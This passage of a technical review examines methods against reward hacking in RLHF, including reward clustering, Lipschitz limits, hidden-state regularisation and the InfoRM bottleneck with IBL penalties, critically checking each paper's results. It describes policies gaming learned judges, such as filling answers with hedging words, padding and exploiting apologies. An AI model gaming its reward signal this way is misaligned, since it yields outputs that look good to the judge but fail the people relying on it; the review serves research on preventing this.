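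Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking with any function under GRPO, and PAR was only slightly better than plain training late in the run. Linear scaling has no effect under GRPO, which cancels it exactly by subtracting the average score and dividing by the spread. They think GRPO was stable because it has no critic. If so, much of PAR's benefit under PPO may come from making the critic's task easier rather than from lowering false peaks. But GRPO does not prevent reward hacking in general, since models trained with it exploited the maths judges of Lyu and colleagues. Fu and colleagues' results also all come from one small base model, although PAR kept its win rate over one pass through a second set of dialogues, HH-RLHF.

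### Oversensitive judges

A sigmoid mainly reduces the reward for very high scores. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) address small differences between scores. Many prompts have several equally good answers, but a judge that gives continuous scores almost never scores two of them the same, which they call oversensitivity. If the differences follow a pattern, such as a slight preference for cautious wording, the policy can learn it. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the spread of scores within each group, which turns small differences into full-sized weights.

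Their example prompt asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Skywork V1, a widely used judge, gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles there that year. Jack Sock, who did not, scored −18.8, slightly above Farah.

Viswanathan and colleagues replace accuracy with two measures. Let $u$ be the true quality of a response, which they assume comes in whole-number levels, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest gap in score that counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher by more than $\epsilon$. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within $\epsilon$ of each other:

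$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big), \qquad S(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big).$$

On the Wimbledon prompt, with ties at 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%. Most benchmarks measure only discriminative ability, so a judge can score very well on them and still be highly oversensitive.

These measures also refine the finding by Razin and colleagues that a wide spread of scores speeds up learning. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that a spread between good and bad responses helps the policy improve, but that a spread among equally good responses leads it to learn the judge's quirks.

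### The limit of 5/6

Raising the tolerance $\epsilon$ increases specificity but lowers discriminative ability. Viswanathan and colleagues calculate the best possible compromise for a simple judge. True quality has two levels, and the average score for the upper level is one unit higher than for the lower. The judge adds an error to each score, and this error is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. For tolerances between 0 and 1,

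$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad S(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2-\epsilon), \qquad \frac{D(\epsilon)+S(\epsilon)}{2} = \frac12 + \epsilon - \frac34\epsilon^2.$$

With no tolerance, the judge ranks every good response above every bad one but never gives two equally good responses the same score, so the average of discriminative ability and specificity is 0.5. The highest average is 5/6, or about 0.83, at $\epsilon = 2/3$, where discriminative ability is 0.78 and specificity is 0.89. If the designer instead rounds every score above the midpoint up to 1 and every score below it down to 0, both measures are perfect.

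This result follows largely from the theorem's assumptions. The errors are assumed to be too small for the scores of the two quality levels to overlap, so a threshold must separate them perfectly, and the designer is assumed to know that threshold. Without overlap, no bad response can score above a good one, which rules out high false peaks. The result therefore applies to small biases within a quality level, not to an exploit that scores 8 when a good answer scores 2.

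An appendix replaces the bounded errors with normally distributed ones. Grouping still gives a higher average of discriminative ability and specificity at every tolerance below one unit, but the gain can be small, and it disappears for a nearly perfect judge. When the standard deviation of the errors is half the gap between levels and there is no tolerance, splitting the scores at the midpoint lowers discriminative ability from 92% to 71% and raises specificity from 0 to 73%. The split therefore averages 72%, compared with 68% for the raw scores at their best tolerance.

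### Clustering the scores

In practice nobody knows the levels in advance, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them for each group of responses to a prompt. They call the method reward clustering:

1. The judge scores each response.
2. It scores each response four more times, with a random 2% of its internal values switched off each time. The spread of these scores is an estimate of the judge's uncertainty. This technique is known as Monte Carlo dropout.
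3. For each pair of responses, the algorithm calculates the probability that their scores really lie within a distance $\Delta$ of each other.
4. It merges responses into clusters, starting with the closest, as long as this probability stays above a threshold $p^*$ for every pair in the cluster.
5. It ranks the clusters by average score, and each response's reward is the rank of its cluster.

If responses $i$ and $j$ have scores $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ with standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, the probability for the pair is

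$$P\big(|r_i - r_j| < \Delta\big) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - (\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - (\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Seven of the answers to the Wimbledon prompt show how this works. For Skywork V1, Viswanathan and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 10 and $p^*$ to 0.8. Suppose every score has a standard deviation of 2.

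| Answer | Won a title in 2019 | Score | Rank after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | 2 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 | 2 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 | 2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 | 1 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | 1 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | 1 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 | 1 |

The scores for Djokovic and Hsieh are 6.9 points apart, and the probability that they belong within 10 points of each other is 0.86, so they share a cluster. Hsieh and Cabal are 7.2 points apart, but Cabal is too far from Djokovic to join them. Clustering removes the false differences among the top three. It also gives Cabal and Farah, two correct answers, the same score as the two wrong ones, which loses the judge's ranking of Cabal above both wrong answers.

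Clustering has an advantage over the sigmoid under GRPO. If all the responses in a group fall into one cluster, the differences between their rewards and the group average are exactly zero, and dividing by the spread cannot enlarge them. That group then affects the policy only through any KL penalty.

However, clustering can worsen the problem of an exploit with a very high score if the groups are too wide. Suppose the judge's uncertainty is negligible in the earlier example, where the baseline, the good answer and the exploit score 0, 2 and 8. With $\Delta$ at 1, they get ranks 1, 2 and 3, so the exploit gains as much over the good answer as the good answer gains over the baseline. With $\Delta$ at 3, the baseline and the good answer share a rank, and only the exploit gets a higher reward.

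The right width $\Delta$ differs greatly between judges. Viswanathan and colleagues chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ using 13 handwritten prompts, and $\Delta$ ranged from 0.08 for one judge to 10 for two others. The extra scoring made GRPO training take about 15% longer.

### Results on prompts with several right answers

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 contains prompts that can have several correct answers alongside wrong ones. Viswanathan and colleagues treated all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad. They counted two scores as tied if the difference between them was less than 10% of the prompt's normalised range. They tested four published judges, including GRM, whose training regularises the judge's internal states.

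| Judge | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 |

The average of the two measures rose for every judge, by between 1.5 and 11.4 points. GRM gained most, but it also lost the most ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. It failed to score the correct answer clearly above the wrong one in 3.0% of pairs before clustering and in 17.4% afterwards. Viswanathan and colleagues describe the losses in discriminative ability as modest, which seems fair for the two Skywork judges but not for GRM.

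RewardBench 2's own accuracy measure is stricter because it requires every correct answer to a prompt to score above every wrong one. On this measure, GRM fell from 83.3% to 35.3% and Skywork V1 from 99.0% to 74.5%. These drops would matter in training if the policy lost more from the differences that clustering removes than it gained from those it keeps, and only a training run can test that.

Simpler methods did not give the same benefit. Splitting the scores at the median raised specificity to about 60% but cut discriminative ability to about 67%, so the average was lower than with the raw scores. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores changed little for the Skywork judges and lowered the average for the other two. Averaging the four dropout scores without grouping them did not help either, so the gains seem to come from the grouping.

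The reported specificity for Skywork V1 is inconsistent. It is 52.5% in the main results but 43.6% in an appendix, at the setting marked as the default, which is barely above the 42.4% for the raw scores. The appendix varies the number of dropout scores, with almost no effect, so the gain for this judge may depend on a setting that the paper doesn't report.

### A planted preference for hedging

To test whether clustering prevents reward hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues built judges with a known flaw. They sampled responses to prompts with precise instructions that a program could check, such as a required format. In most of the training pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, the responses were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". The hedging pairs made up 10% of one training set and 20% of another.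 The judges trained on these sets rewarded correctness and, to a smaller extent, hedging.

Policies trained on the raw scores first became more correct and then less so. With 20% hedging pairs, they filled their responses with hedging words and became less correct. By step 112, one policy's answer to a riddle used the word "possibly" in nearly every clause. With clustering, the policy hedged a little, settled on a plain answer by step 64, and gave the same answer at step 112. Correctness held up over three runs.

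Clipping worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the flaw carries more weight, clipping harms the main goal instead of containing the exploit. This is probably because clipping removes differences at the ends of the scale, whatever their cause. The most correct responses are often at the top end, so clipping can hide their advantage while hedging still affects how responses in the middle are ranked. Clustering removes small differences throughout the scale, and the hedging bonus was designed to be smaller than the reward for correctness.

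Almost any answer can include hedging, so this false peak is broad. Clustering can still remove it because whether clustering works depends on the peak's height, not its width. However, the experiment fits the theory closely because the researchers chose a small flaw. It doesn't show whether clustering can remove flaws that raise the score more than a genuine improvement does.

### Training with four published judges

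The last experiment used the four published judges, whose flaws nobody had planted. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 60,000 prompts, half from maths and instruction-following sets and half from real conversations with chatbots. They ran each judge with and without clustering, at two weights of the KL penalty and with three random seeds. They tested the policies on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, a test of instruction-following. They report that clustering was significantly better in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14.

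The table shows accuracy on MATH, in percent, with the standard deviation over the three seeds. Before this training, the model scored 47.2%.

| Judge | $\beta = 0.01$, raw | $\beta = 0.01$, clustered | $\beta = 0.05$, raw | $\beta = 0.05$, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
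| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

The claim that clustering never made results significantly worse depends on how Viswanathan and colleagues define significance. With Skywork V2 and the heavier KL penalty, average accuracy fell by 18 points after clustering. If two runs scored about 50%, the third must have scored close to zero. That one failure made the standard deviation so large that the drop did not count as significant. Under this definition, an occasional collapse is less likely to count as significant than a small but consistent drop.

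Viswanathan and colleagues explain that the policy in the failed run answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. They saw the same failure with raw scores, so they do not blame clustering. But the three raw-score runs with this judge and KL weight all scored close to 52%. One failure in three clustered runs is too little evidence to decide whether clustering contributed.

With the same judge and the lighter penalty, accuracy fell by 2.3 points, more than either standard deviation. This did not count as a regression either, because the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages overlap. The rule was equally strict on improvements. If clustering had no effect, chance would produce only about one significant improvement in 24 comparisons, far fewer than the ten observed. The comparisons aren't independent, since the three tests use the same policies, but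 the overall advantage is probably real.

On MATH, clustering helped most where plain training had sharply reduced accuracy. With ArmoRM, it raised average accuracy by 19 and 24 points, but the policies still scored below the untrained model. With GRM and the lighter KL penalty, clustering added 6.4 points, again without reaching the untrained model's score. Raising the KL weight to 0.05 on GRM's raw scores helped more, adding 9.0 points, and clustering then added only another 0.5.

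Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that all their training runs used one base model and one algorithm, GRPO. They did not compare clustering with a sigmoid, so it is unclear which works better or whether they would work well together. All three tests have answers that a program can check. None measures the quality of open-ended conversation, which made up half of the training prompts and is where developers most need a learned judge.

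## Regularising the judge while it is trained

Transforming the scores changes how much the judge's mistakes pay, but the mistakes remain. Designers who train their own judge can also try to stop false peaks from forming, usually by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\Omega(r).$$

The term $\Omega$ measures a property of the judge that the designers take as a sign of unreliable scores, such as steep slopes or different scores for paraphrases. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the term's weight.

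### Limiting the judge's slope

The most direct choice of $\Omega$ is steepness. A judge is $K$-Lipschitz if the scores of two outputs never differ by more than $K$ times the distance between them:

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le K\,\|x - x'\|.$$

For a smooth judge, this means that the slope never exceeds $K$. Training cannot check every point, so it samples some points $\hat x$ and penalises any excess there:

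$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \|\nabla_x r(\hat x)\| - K\big)^2\Big].$$

This gradient measures how the score changes with the judge's input, whereas gradient regularisation of the policy concerns changes in the policy's parameters. Unlike smoothing a fixed judge, the penalty adds no computation when the judge later scores an output.

A bell-shaped peak of height $h$ and width $w$ has a maximum slope of $h/(w\sqrt e)$. For the three peaks on a line used earlier, the maximum slope is 0.6 for the true peak, 24.3 for the narrow false peak and 1.2 for the broad one. If the slope limit $K$ is 1.5, a peak of width 0.05 can be at most 0.12 high, so the narrow false peak almost disappears, while the broad one stays at its full height of 2.

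The idea was used earlier in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. The judge, called a discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) studied a version that reuses stored experience. On difficult control problems, the agent needed a local Lipschitz constraint on the discriminator to match the expert in a reasonable number of steps. How consistently the discriminator satisfied this constraint strongly predicted the agent's performance.

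These results concern the trained agent, but they show more stable learning rather than less reward hacking. The setting also favours the constraint more than RLHF does, because the discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour and the penalty is updated to cover it. If developers freeze a judge before reinforcement learning, its slope is limited only near the points sampled during its own training, and the policy may soon leave that region.

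For text, a designer would have to measure the slope over the words' numerical representations. The language-model methods below constrain other things instead.

### Keeping the ability to write

To turn a language model into a judge, developers usually replace the layer that predicts the next word with a scoring layer that starts with random weights. Preference training then changes the model's internal representations (its hidden states) to suit this layer, which may destroy general knowledge that would have helped the judge score unfamiliar responses.

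*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) keeps both layers and trains them together:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

In the simplest version, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to generate the chosen response. Both layers use the same hidden states, so those states have to stay useful for generating text. The method produced GRM, one of the four published judges in the clustering experiments. The paper reports higher accuracy on unfamiliar data and less overoptimisation of the policy.

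*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) later compared judges trained from two small Google models on a smaller and a larger set of preferences. The table gives their average accuracy on RewardBench, in percent. The margin loss requires a wider gap between the two scores than the plain loss does.

| Loss | Gemma 2B, smaller set | Gemma 2B, larger set | Gemma 2 2B, smaller set | Gemma 2 2B, larger set |
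|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 61.1 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 76.4 |
| With a margin | 62.1 | 69.4 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| With a text loss (GRM) | 65.0 | 69.8 | 78.8 | 75.8 |

The text loss added 3.9 and 11.3 points for the two models on the smaller set. On the larger set, it raised one model's score by 2.5 points and lowered the other's by 0.6, so it seems to help mainly when there are few comparisons. Even on the smaller set, label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, did about as well for Gemma 2B, at 65.8%. The averages also don't show losses in individual categories. With the larger set, the text loss raised Gemma 2B's accuracy on safety from 65.5% to 80.3% but lowered it on reasoning from 71.9% to 61.8%.

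These figures measure only the judge. Viswanathan and colleagues found that policies trained on GRM's raw scores with a light KL penalty became worse at maths, but they did not test an unregularised version of GRM, so their results do not show whether regularisation limited the harm.

### Centring the scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, blame overoptimisation on the size of the hidden states. The score is the product of the last layer's weights $W$ and the hidden state $h$, which can be written as

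$$r = \|W\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between them. In their runs $\|W\|$ stayed close to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss always rewards a wider gap, so training stretched the difference between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses. Hong and colleagues argue that the lengths of the hidden states then vary too much, and that the judge becomes overconfident and fails on unfamiliar text.

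Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, penalises the square of the average score in each training batch $B$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i}) + r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]\right)^2.$$

Suppose a batch has two pairs, scored 3 and −1, and 2 and 0. The average is 1, so the penalty is 1 before weighting. Subtracting 1 from every score removes the penalty and leaves both gaps unchanged. The penalty therefore fixes the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves open, and because batches mix prompts at random, it also discourages constants that differ from prompt to prompt. It does not limit extreme scores, since multiplying the shifted scores by ten, to 20 and −20, and 10 and −10, leaves the penalty at zero.

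Hong and colleagues explain the method differently, using a gradient that pulls each response back in proportion to its own score. This would limit outliers, but it is the gradient of a penalty on the average squared score. The formula they print pushes every response in the batch by the same amount. Either the explanation or the printed formula must be wrong, so a developer copying the method would need to check which one the code follows. The regularised judges' hidden states did vary much less in length in the measurements.

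The tests used ArmoRM, another of the four published judges, as the gold judge. It labelled responses from 17 language models, and smaller judges were trained on 51,200 comparisons. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed, measured agreement with the gold judge. One plain judge scored 0.705 on new prompts, but 0.587 when the responses to new prompts also came from four unfamiliar models. The regularised judges agreed best with the gold judge on all four test sets.

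Other losses in the same experiment only partly support the diagnosis. A loss that stretches the gaps further gave worse judges than the plain loss, as expected if the diagnosis is right. But a loss that divides out the size of the scores also gave worse judges, which Hong and colleagues take to mean that the length of the hidden state carries useful information.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each kind of judge. The gold score stopped improving in the second half of training with the plain judge but kept rising with the regularised one. This is evidence of a better policy, though the plain run levelled off without collapsing, so there was little overoptimisation to prevent.

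The 8-billion-parameter judges were tested on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses separately from their content. The more elaborate style belongs to the better response in easy pairs and to the worse response in hard pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent for different penalty weights.

| $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
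| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Overall accuracy did not change, because the judge gained about as much on hard pairs as it lost on easy ones, as one would expect if it relied less on style. This exchange is worthwhile for a judge used in training, because a policy can add style to any answer. Hong and colleagues also cite a finding that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the trained policy's quality, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it.

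The policy trained on the judge with $\lambda = 0.001$ wrote responses averaging 1,337 in length, against 2,180 for the policy trained on the plain judge. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.02%, against 8.41%. The abstract reports this as a 7% increase, but the difference is 0.6 percentage points on 805 prompts, which could easily be noise. The drop in length is the more reliable result, and it suggests that the regularised judge rewarded padding less.

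*BaseReward* (2025), which presents a recipe for training judges that score text and images, tested a related penalty. The penalty is the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, so it pushes each pair to centre on zero separately. After trying weights from 0 to 0.1, the developers left it out of their default training.

### Equal scores for paraphrases

A designer can also train the judge to ignore harmless changes directly. The judge in *reWordBench* learns to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. With a squared difference as the penalty, the loss is

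$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y))^2\big].$$

This is close to average smoothing over paraphrases, except that the developer generates the paraphrases once, when training the judge, rather than at every step of the policy's training. The default $\alpha$ was 10, which is strict. A difference of 0.5 between the scores of a response and its paraphrase would add a penalty of 2.5, nearly seven times the Bradley-Terry loss of 0.37 in the blue-sky example. The paper checks quality as well as robustness, because a judge that gave every response the same score would also satisfy the penalty.

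The training data was HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations. Training on paraphrases also made the judge more robust to quite different changes, and a larger $\alpha$ strengthened this effect. On the Chat Hard subset of RewardBench, *reWordBench* reports that the regularised judge lost about half as much accuracy under such changes as a standard one. It did not become more robust on the Safety subset, presumably because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. Paraphrase training therefore seems to flatten the reward landscape only around the kinds of text it covers.

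A language model rated outputs obtained with the regularised judge above those obtained with a standard judge in up to 59% of cases. The comparison counted identical outputs as ties. Two separately trained policies would rarely write identical responses, so both judges were probably used to choose among the same samples. If so, the result shows that the regularised judge selects better outputs, but it does not show whether that judge would resist reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

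*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) presents a newer method, which adds a regularisation term based on how well a response's meaning fits the prompt, as measured by a separate model that stays fixed while the judge is trained. The method raised accuracy on Chat Hard by more than 4% for judges of 2 and 9 billion parameters. The same limit applies here, because the paper tested the method's effect on outputs with best-of-$n$ sampling, not reinforcement learning.

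### A judge with a bottleneck

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) limits how much information about a response the judge can use to score it. The judge first compresses the response into a short list of numbers, the latent representation, and computes the score from that list alone. Training penalises the amount of information stored in the list, so the judge should keep only what helps to predict people's preferences.

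In the language of information theory, the judge should maximise

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the pair of responses, $S$ the latent representation and $Y$ the preference. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The weight $\beta$ is separate from the weight of the policy's KL penalty. Nobody can compute these terms exactly for long texts, so training uses an approximation:

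1. An encoder reads a response and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of 128 or 256 latent numbers.
2. It draws the latent representation at random, $s = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution.
3. A small network $g$ turns $s$ into a score.
4. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus a charge for every latent number that departs from pure noise.

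The full loss for a chosen response $c$ and a rejected response $r$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(g(s_c) - g(s_r)\big) + \beta \sum_{j \in \{c,r\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The $\sigma$ outside the brackets is the logistic function. For a single latent number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL term equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2)$. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the term is zero, but the number is then drawn from the same distribution for every response and carries no information about any of them. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the number is precise and the term is 3.81. At $\beta = 0.1$ that adds 0.38 to the loss, about as much as the preference loss on the blue-sky pair. Storing such a precise number therefore reduces the total loss only if it lowers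 the preference loss by more than 0.38.

The bottleneck removes information that does not help to predict the labels. It cannot identify a feature that predicts the labels for the wrong reason, such as length, which also takes fewer bits to encode than a subtle assessment of quality. The approximation also penalises all retained information about the response, useful or not, because it replaces $I(X;S \mid Y)$ with the larger $I(X;S)$. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the bottleneck keeps or drops length.

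Miao and colleagues ran a gold-judge test in which a 7-billion-parameter model labelled the comparisons and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. They trained judges both on the correct labels and on labels with 25% flipped. With a standard judge of 1.4 billion parameters, the policy's gold score fell as it moved away from its starting point, and the fall was worse with flipped labels. With the bottleneck judge, the gold and proxy scores rose together in both cases. This is direct evidence that the bottleneck helped the trained policy. The flipped labels are a fair imitation of disagreement between human raters, but they are random errors, which a judge can discard as noise, and a consistent preference for long answers would be harder to filter out.

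### Hacked responses as outliers

The follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), also uses the latent representation to penalise the policy. When responses were plotted by their latent representations, most of those produced after reinforcement learning fell among the original model's responses, but those that GPT-4 had marked as hacked lay far outside. This pattern appeared with four policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 sets of prompts.

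To measure how far outside a response lies, the researchers use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the original responses vary:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-m)}.$$

Here $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the latent representations of the original model's responses. The covariance matrix records how much each component of the representation varies and how the components vary together.

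Suppose the latent representation has only two numbers, one that rises with length and one that rises with detail. Among the original responses, both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, since longer responses usually contain more detail. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^2 = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 1.6\,ab}{0.36}$$

for a response with length $a$ and detail $b$. A long, detailed response at $(2, 2)$ has $D^2 = 4.44$ and a distance of 2.11. A long response with little detail, at $(2, -2)$, has $D^2 = 40$ and a distance of 6.32. In ordinary distance, both are 2.83 from the centre. The Mahalanobis distance singles out the padded response because that combination was rare in the original model's writing.

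The choice of distance measure mattered. Hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily under ordinary distance, and the angle between representations was close to zero for all responses. The bottleneck also mattered, since outliers in a standard judge's hidden states did not reliably correspond to hacking.

The penalty, called Information Bottleneck Latent (IBL) regularisation, multiplies this distance $D$ by $\gamma$ and subtracts it from the score, so the policy maximises $r - \gamma D$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the setting that worked best, the detailed response loses 0.21 and the padded one 0.63. The padded response therefore keeps the higher penalised score only if it led by more than 0.42 in the proxy score.

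The distance can also flag unusual responses. If the original responses follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, and in two dimensions it exceeds 9.21 for only 1% of them. The padded response is far above this limit, and the detailed one is below it. The share of responses over the limit is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, which Miao and colleagues track during training. They discard the most unusual original responses before fitting the distribution. This makes the rest look more normally distributed, but it also shrinks $\Sigma$, which makes false alarms more likely.

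With 128 latent numbers, an ordinary response is about 11.3 from the centre, and the 1% limit is about 13.0. At $\gamma = 0.1$, a response at the limit therefore loses only 0.17 more than an ordinary one. The penalty protects strongly only against responses that are much further out.

The KL penalty compares the probabilities of words, so it penalises a policy for new wording even when the meaning stays the same. IBL allows new wording as long as the response's latent representation stays close to those of the original model. Like the KL penalty, it still penalises good responses that are unlike the original model's and does not penalise faults that the model already had.

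The outliers also depend on what counted as hacking. GPT-4's instructions listed severe repetition, needless refusal and straying off topic, which are all conspicuous changes in style or content. A fluent answer with an invented fact would not have been marked, so its position in the latent space is unknown. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a similarly conspicuous exploit, in which the judge scored apologies highly and the policy used them until training collapsed. The policy's hidden states differed clearly between hacked and normal responses, but they also differed for the same response at different stages of training, so a fixed reference for normal behaviour may go out of date.

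### How close the penalty comes to pessimism

Miao and colleagues claim that IBL is theoretically equivalent to pessimism, which scores an output by a low estimate of its quality when the judge is uncertain. Their argument concerns one judge whose weights are uncertain, but pessimism can also use disagreement among several judges to measure uncertainty.

The proof assumes a judge that multiplies the latent representation by a list of weights, $r(x) = w^\top h(x)$. Training gives an estimate $\hat w$, and the true weights lie within some distance $\sqrt B$ of it. That distance is strict in directions where the preference data varied a lot and loose where it varied little. The worst score that any weights in this region give to a response is

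$$\min_{w}\; w^\top h(x) = \hat w^\top h(x) - \sqrt B\,\sqrt{h(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} h(x)}.$$

The subtracted term is the Mahalanobis distance from zero. Moving the centre from zero to the original model's average gives IBL. The penalty makes intuitive sense because if the data never contained long responses with little detail, it provides little evidence about how to weigh length against detail, and a cautious judge should give such responses lower scores.

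But the real method differs from the proof at several points:

- The real judge computes its score with a small neural network, so no single list of weights describes it.
- The proof treats chosen and rejected responses as independent draws from the original model. In fact each pair answers the same prompt, and the comparisons in the experiments came from public datasets, not from the policies being trained.
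- It swaps the order of averaging and taking the minimum. The original objective looks for the single worst set of weights for all responses together. The penalty allows a different worst set for each response, which is more pessimistic.

The proof gives a reason to expect that the distance tracks uncertainty, but the method meets none of these conditions exactly, so "equivalent" is too strong a word.

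### Training four policies

The main experiments used PPO to train Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on equal numbers of prompts asking for help and prompts testing for harmful answers. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses from the trained policies twice, once in each order. The fairest baseline in the main tables is a policy trained with a standard judge and a KL penalty, because plain training without the penalty deteriorated late in the run. Each cell shows the percentage of wins and losses against that baseline; the rest were ties.

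| Policy | Bottleneck judge, helpful | Bottleneck judge, harmless | With IBL, helpful | With IBL, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 71.2 / 6.9 | 42.1 / 18.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 76.1 / 8.8 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 64.8 / 11.3 | 33.9 / 27.1 |

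On helpful prompts, the bottleneck judge won easily. On harmless prompts, it lost to the KL penalty with two of the four policies, although Miao and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms existing judges. Its win rate on harmless prompts also fell late in training, which they attribute to residual hacking. With IBL added, the decline stopped and the judge won every comparison.

The case for replacing the KL penalty with IBL is less clear. When both methods used the bottleneck judge, IBL won 51 to 62% of comparisons on helpful prompts and lost 13 to 17%. On harmless prompts its lead was small, with 30 to 33% won and 24 to 28% lost. This fits the claim that a KL penalty limits useful change in the policy, since IBL's advantage was larger on helpful prompts, where the policy had most to learn.

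Another run used twice as many helpful prompts as harmless ones, which made hacking less likely. On harmless prompts, IBL then led the bottleneck judge alone by 28.5% to 19.8%, a smaller lead than for any policy in the main runs. This supports the explanation that IBL works by preventing hacking, since its advantage should shrink when there is less hacking to prevent.

Some of the other evidence is circular. Miao and colleagues show that IBL keeps the outlier probability low throughout training, but that probability is calculated from the same distance that IBL penalises. A low value shows that the penalty reduces the distance, but not that the responses are good. To assess quality, they rely on GPT-4, which they also used to identify hacked responses. Unlike the earlier paper, this one has no gold judge.

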